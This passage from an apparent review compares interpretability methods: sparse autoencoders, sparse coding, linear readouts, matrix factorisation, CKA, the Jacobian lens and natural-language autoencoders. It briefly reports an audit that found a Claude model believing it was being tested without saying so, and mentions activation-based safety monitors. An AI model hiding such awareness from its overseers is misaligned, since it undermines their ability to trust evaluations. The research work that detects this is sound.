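Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the problem is how autoencoders learn their directions, not sparse recovery itself. They created artificial activations from known concepts and tested on combinations of concepts withheld from training. They compared autoencoders and linear readouts with classical sparse coding, which has no fixed encoder and instead solves an optimisation problem for each input to find the coefficients that best balance accurate reconstruction against sparsity.

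When sparse coding used the true directions, a classifier could detect a concept in new combinations with about 0.97 accuracy. When sparse coding had to learn the directions itself, accuracy was 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear readout. With thousands of concepts, it learned poor directions and was less accurate than the readout. The autoencoders' latents were not consistently better than raw activations at any size.

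To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' directions but replaced their encoders with sparse coding. This brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the directions were wrong. In a test with 100 concepts, more data fixed the problem for sparse coding, raising the correlation between recovered and true concept values from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 training examples. More data did not fix the problem for the autoencoders.

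They also compared the three methods on real activations from two language models, using eight text-classification datasets:

| Classifier fitted to | Pythia-70M: accuracy (%) | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Sparse coding coefficients | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. If sparse coding and raw activations were equally good, sparse coding would still win on at least six of eight datasets about 14% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that it is better than the linear readout. These datasets contain no withheld combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds them in natural text. The advantage they found on new combinations therefore remains untested in language models.

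#### Editing a chess position

Davis and colleagues compared readouts and autoencoders in a transformer that learned chess from lists of moves. In each test, they tried to delete the piece the model was most likely to move from its internal representation of the board by subtracting a direction from the activations. They then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

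The average was 88% with directions from linear readouts and about 41% with directions based on autoencoder latents. The unedited model also scores 41.0%, because it already assigns some probability to moves by other pieces, so the autoencoder edits did almost nothing. Random vectors of the same length as the readout directions also had little effect, which shows that the readout directions matter for the model's output.

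Part of the difference was visible before any editing. At their best layers, readouts identified the contents of a square with 95% accuracy from raw activations and 88% from latents. The rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals, so the autoencoder rebuilds activations well but loses some information about the contents of squares.

Davis and colleagues think the main reason is that nothing in an autoencoder's training rewards it for separating pieces and squares the way chess does. The choice of sparsity may also matter. Their autoencoders used about 14 active latents on average, too few to give each of the around 30 pieces in an early-game position its own latent. A less sparse autoencoder might have done better.

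An earlier study by Karvonen and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, gives a less extreme result. For chess, the best autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from selected latents, compared with 0.98 for linear readouts. Autoencoders fitted to an untrained network scored only 0.01, so the trained network's latents contained information it had learned. When each board property had to be matched to a single latent, the best score was 0.48.

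These comparisons all favour the linear readout in one respect, because researchers train it on the labels they then use to test it. They show that a readout is usually the better tool for a concept someone can already define, but they do not measure how well an autoencoder finds concepts that nobody had considered.

### Controls for discovered concepts

Methods that discover concepts need controls as much as readouts do, because people can often find a plausible description for a set of examples. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. They scored each latent by how well a language model could predict its activity from a written description. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A description that predicts a latent's activity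 well is therefore weak evidence that training found a meaningful direction.

Some tests do separate trained directions from random ones. When GPT-2 had to work out which person in a sentence receives something, edits through trained latents controlled the answer much better than edits through latents with random directions.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks need this kind of decomposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the original evidence for superposition came from architectural problems and weak tools. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the layer's units are easy to interpret. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds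 widely, researchers could often study individual activations directly, but they would still have to test the names they gave those activations.

### Matrix factorisation and similarity measures

McGrath and colleagues used a simpler method on AlphaZero, alongside their readouts of chess concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations H as a product of two smaller tables:

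H ≈ ZF, with no negative entries in Z or F

Each row of H holds the activations for one square in one position. Each row of F is a pattern across the activations, and Z records how strongly each pattern appears on each square. Because Z and F have no negative entries, patterns can add but never cancel, which often makes them easier to interpret.

The strengths for one pattern form a map of the board. Some of AlphaZero's maps seemed to show where pieces could move, while others had no obvious meaning. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method normally uses fewer patterns than there are activations. It therefore summarises a layer and cannot separate a larger number of features in superposition.

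Similarity measures compare whole representations without breaking them into parts. A common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If X and Y hold two layers' activations for the same inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either layer's activations are rotated. It can show, for example, that two networks process images similarly in their early layers and differently later on.

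A high CKA between two layers is weak evidence that both encode a given concept. Suppose one layer has 100 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, one of which is the king-safety score, and another layer has the same activations without that score. Their CKA is 0.995, even though the second layer lacks the concept. The CKA between the first layer and the king-safety score alone is 0.1, although a linear readout of the score from that layer would have an R² of 1.

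### Translating activations into text

The Jacobian lens finds one direction in a layer's activations for each word or word piece in a language model's vocabulary. To find each direction, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of producing that item, now or later in the text, and average over many contexts. Each direction is a linear readout whose weights come from the model's later layers instead of from labelled examples. The vocabulary serves as a ready-made list of concepts, so an idea without a word of its own may be hard to find.

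Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split vectors for various concepts into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, so explained variance would have been a poor guide to which part had more effect on the model's answers.

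Averaging over contexts can introduce noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, calculate the effects within each group and learn a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the groups that give poor results. The improved lens is still a single linear map at each layer, and it more reliably recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

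Other tools produce whole descriptions of activations in text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model under study, one to turn an activation vector into text and the other to rebuild the vector from that text. As with a sparse autoencoder, the goal is to reconstruct the vector accurately, but the information passes through words instead of a few active latents.

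The descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A researcher looking for other problems might never have fitted a readout for that belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

Such checks are essential because the training does not directly reward true or faithful explanations. The model that writes the description is also far more powerful than a linear readout, so if it names a user's occupation, it may have inferred the occupation from other information in the activations, as a flexible nonlinear readout could.

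Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing networks to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic now bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

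### What each method can establish

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

1. Representation: some predictor does better with the activations than without them.
2. Accessibility: a predictor of a stated type recovers the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: a method recovers the feature's own direction from the activations.
4. Functional substitution: the network behaves the same when reconstructed activations replace the originals.
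5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes that researchers did not use to develop it.

A higher level does not always imply the lower ones. For example, an autoencoder can preserve a network's behaviour without recovering its feature directions. The table applies these levels to the methods above.

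| Method | What it needs | What a success supports | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Labels for each concept | Accessibility to a linear map | Nonlinear storage, a poor fit, another layer or a different definition |
| Intervention along a concept's direction | A direction and a predicted change in output | Causal deployment, if controls rule out other pathways | A poor direction for editing, or a backup copy |
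| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations; a chosen size and sparsity | Functional substitution, if behaviour is preserved; identification only with further evidence about the true directions | The concept may be split among latents or left in the residual |
| Matrix factorisation | Unlabelled, non-negative activations; a chosen number of patterns | Representation, if a pattern predicts a concept on new inputs | The concept may be too minor or too mixed with others to get its own pattern |
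| CKA | Two sets of activations for the same inputs | Overall similarity, which is not a claim about any one feature | Either layer may still contain the concept |
| Jacobian lens | The network's later layers and its vocabulary | Causal deployment, if swapping the directions changes the output as predicted | The concept may have no single word, or affect the output nonlinearly |
| Text description | Two trained language models | Representation, if independent tests confirm the description | The description may simply omit the concept |

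None of these methods establishes mechanistic faithfulness by itself. Some newer methods are meant to do so by breaking up a network's weights instead of its activations, but Shi and colleagues report results only for models of up to about 100 million parameters.

Researchers can also combine the methods. A latent or a text description can suggest a concept, which they then define as a function of the input and test with a readout and an intervention. The test needs examples that were not used to find the concept. If someone searches 12,288 latents unrelated to a concept for the best match on 100 examples, the highest correlation will be around 0.4 by chance, assuming the latents are independent and roughly Gaussian. The same latent's expected correlation on new examples would be zero.
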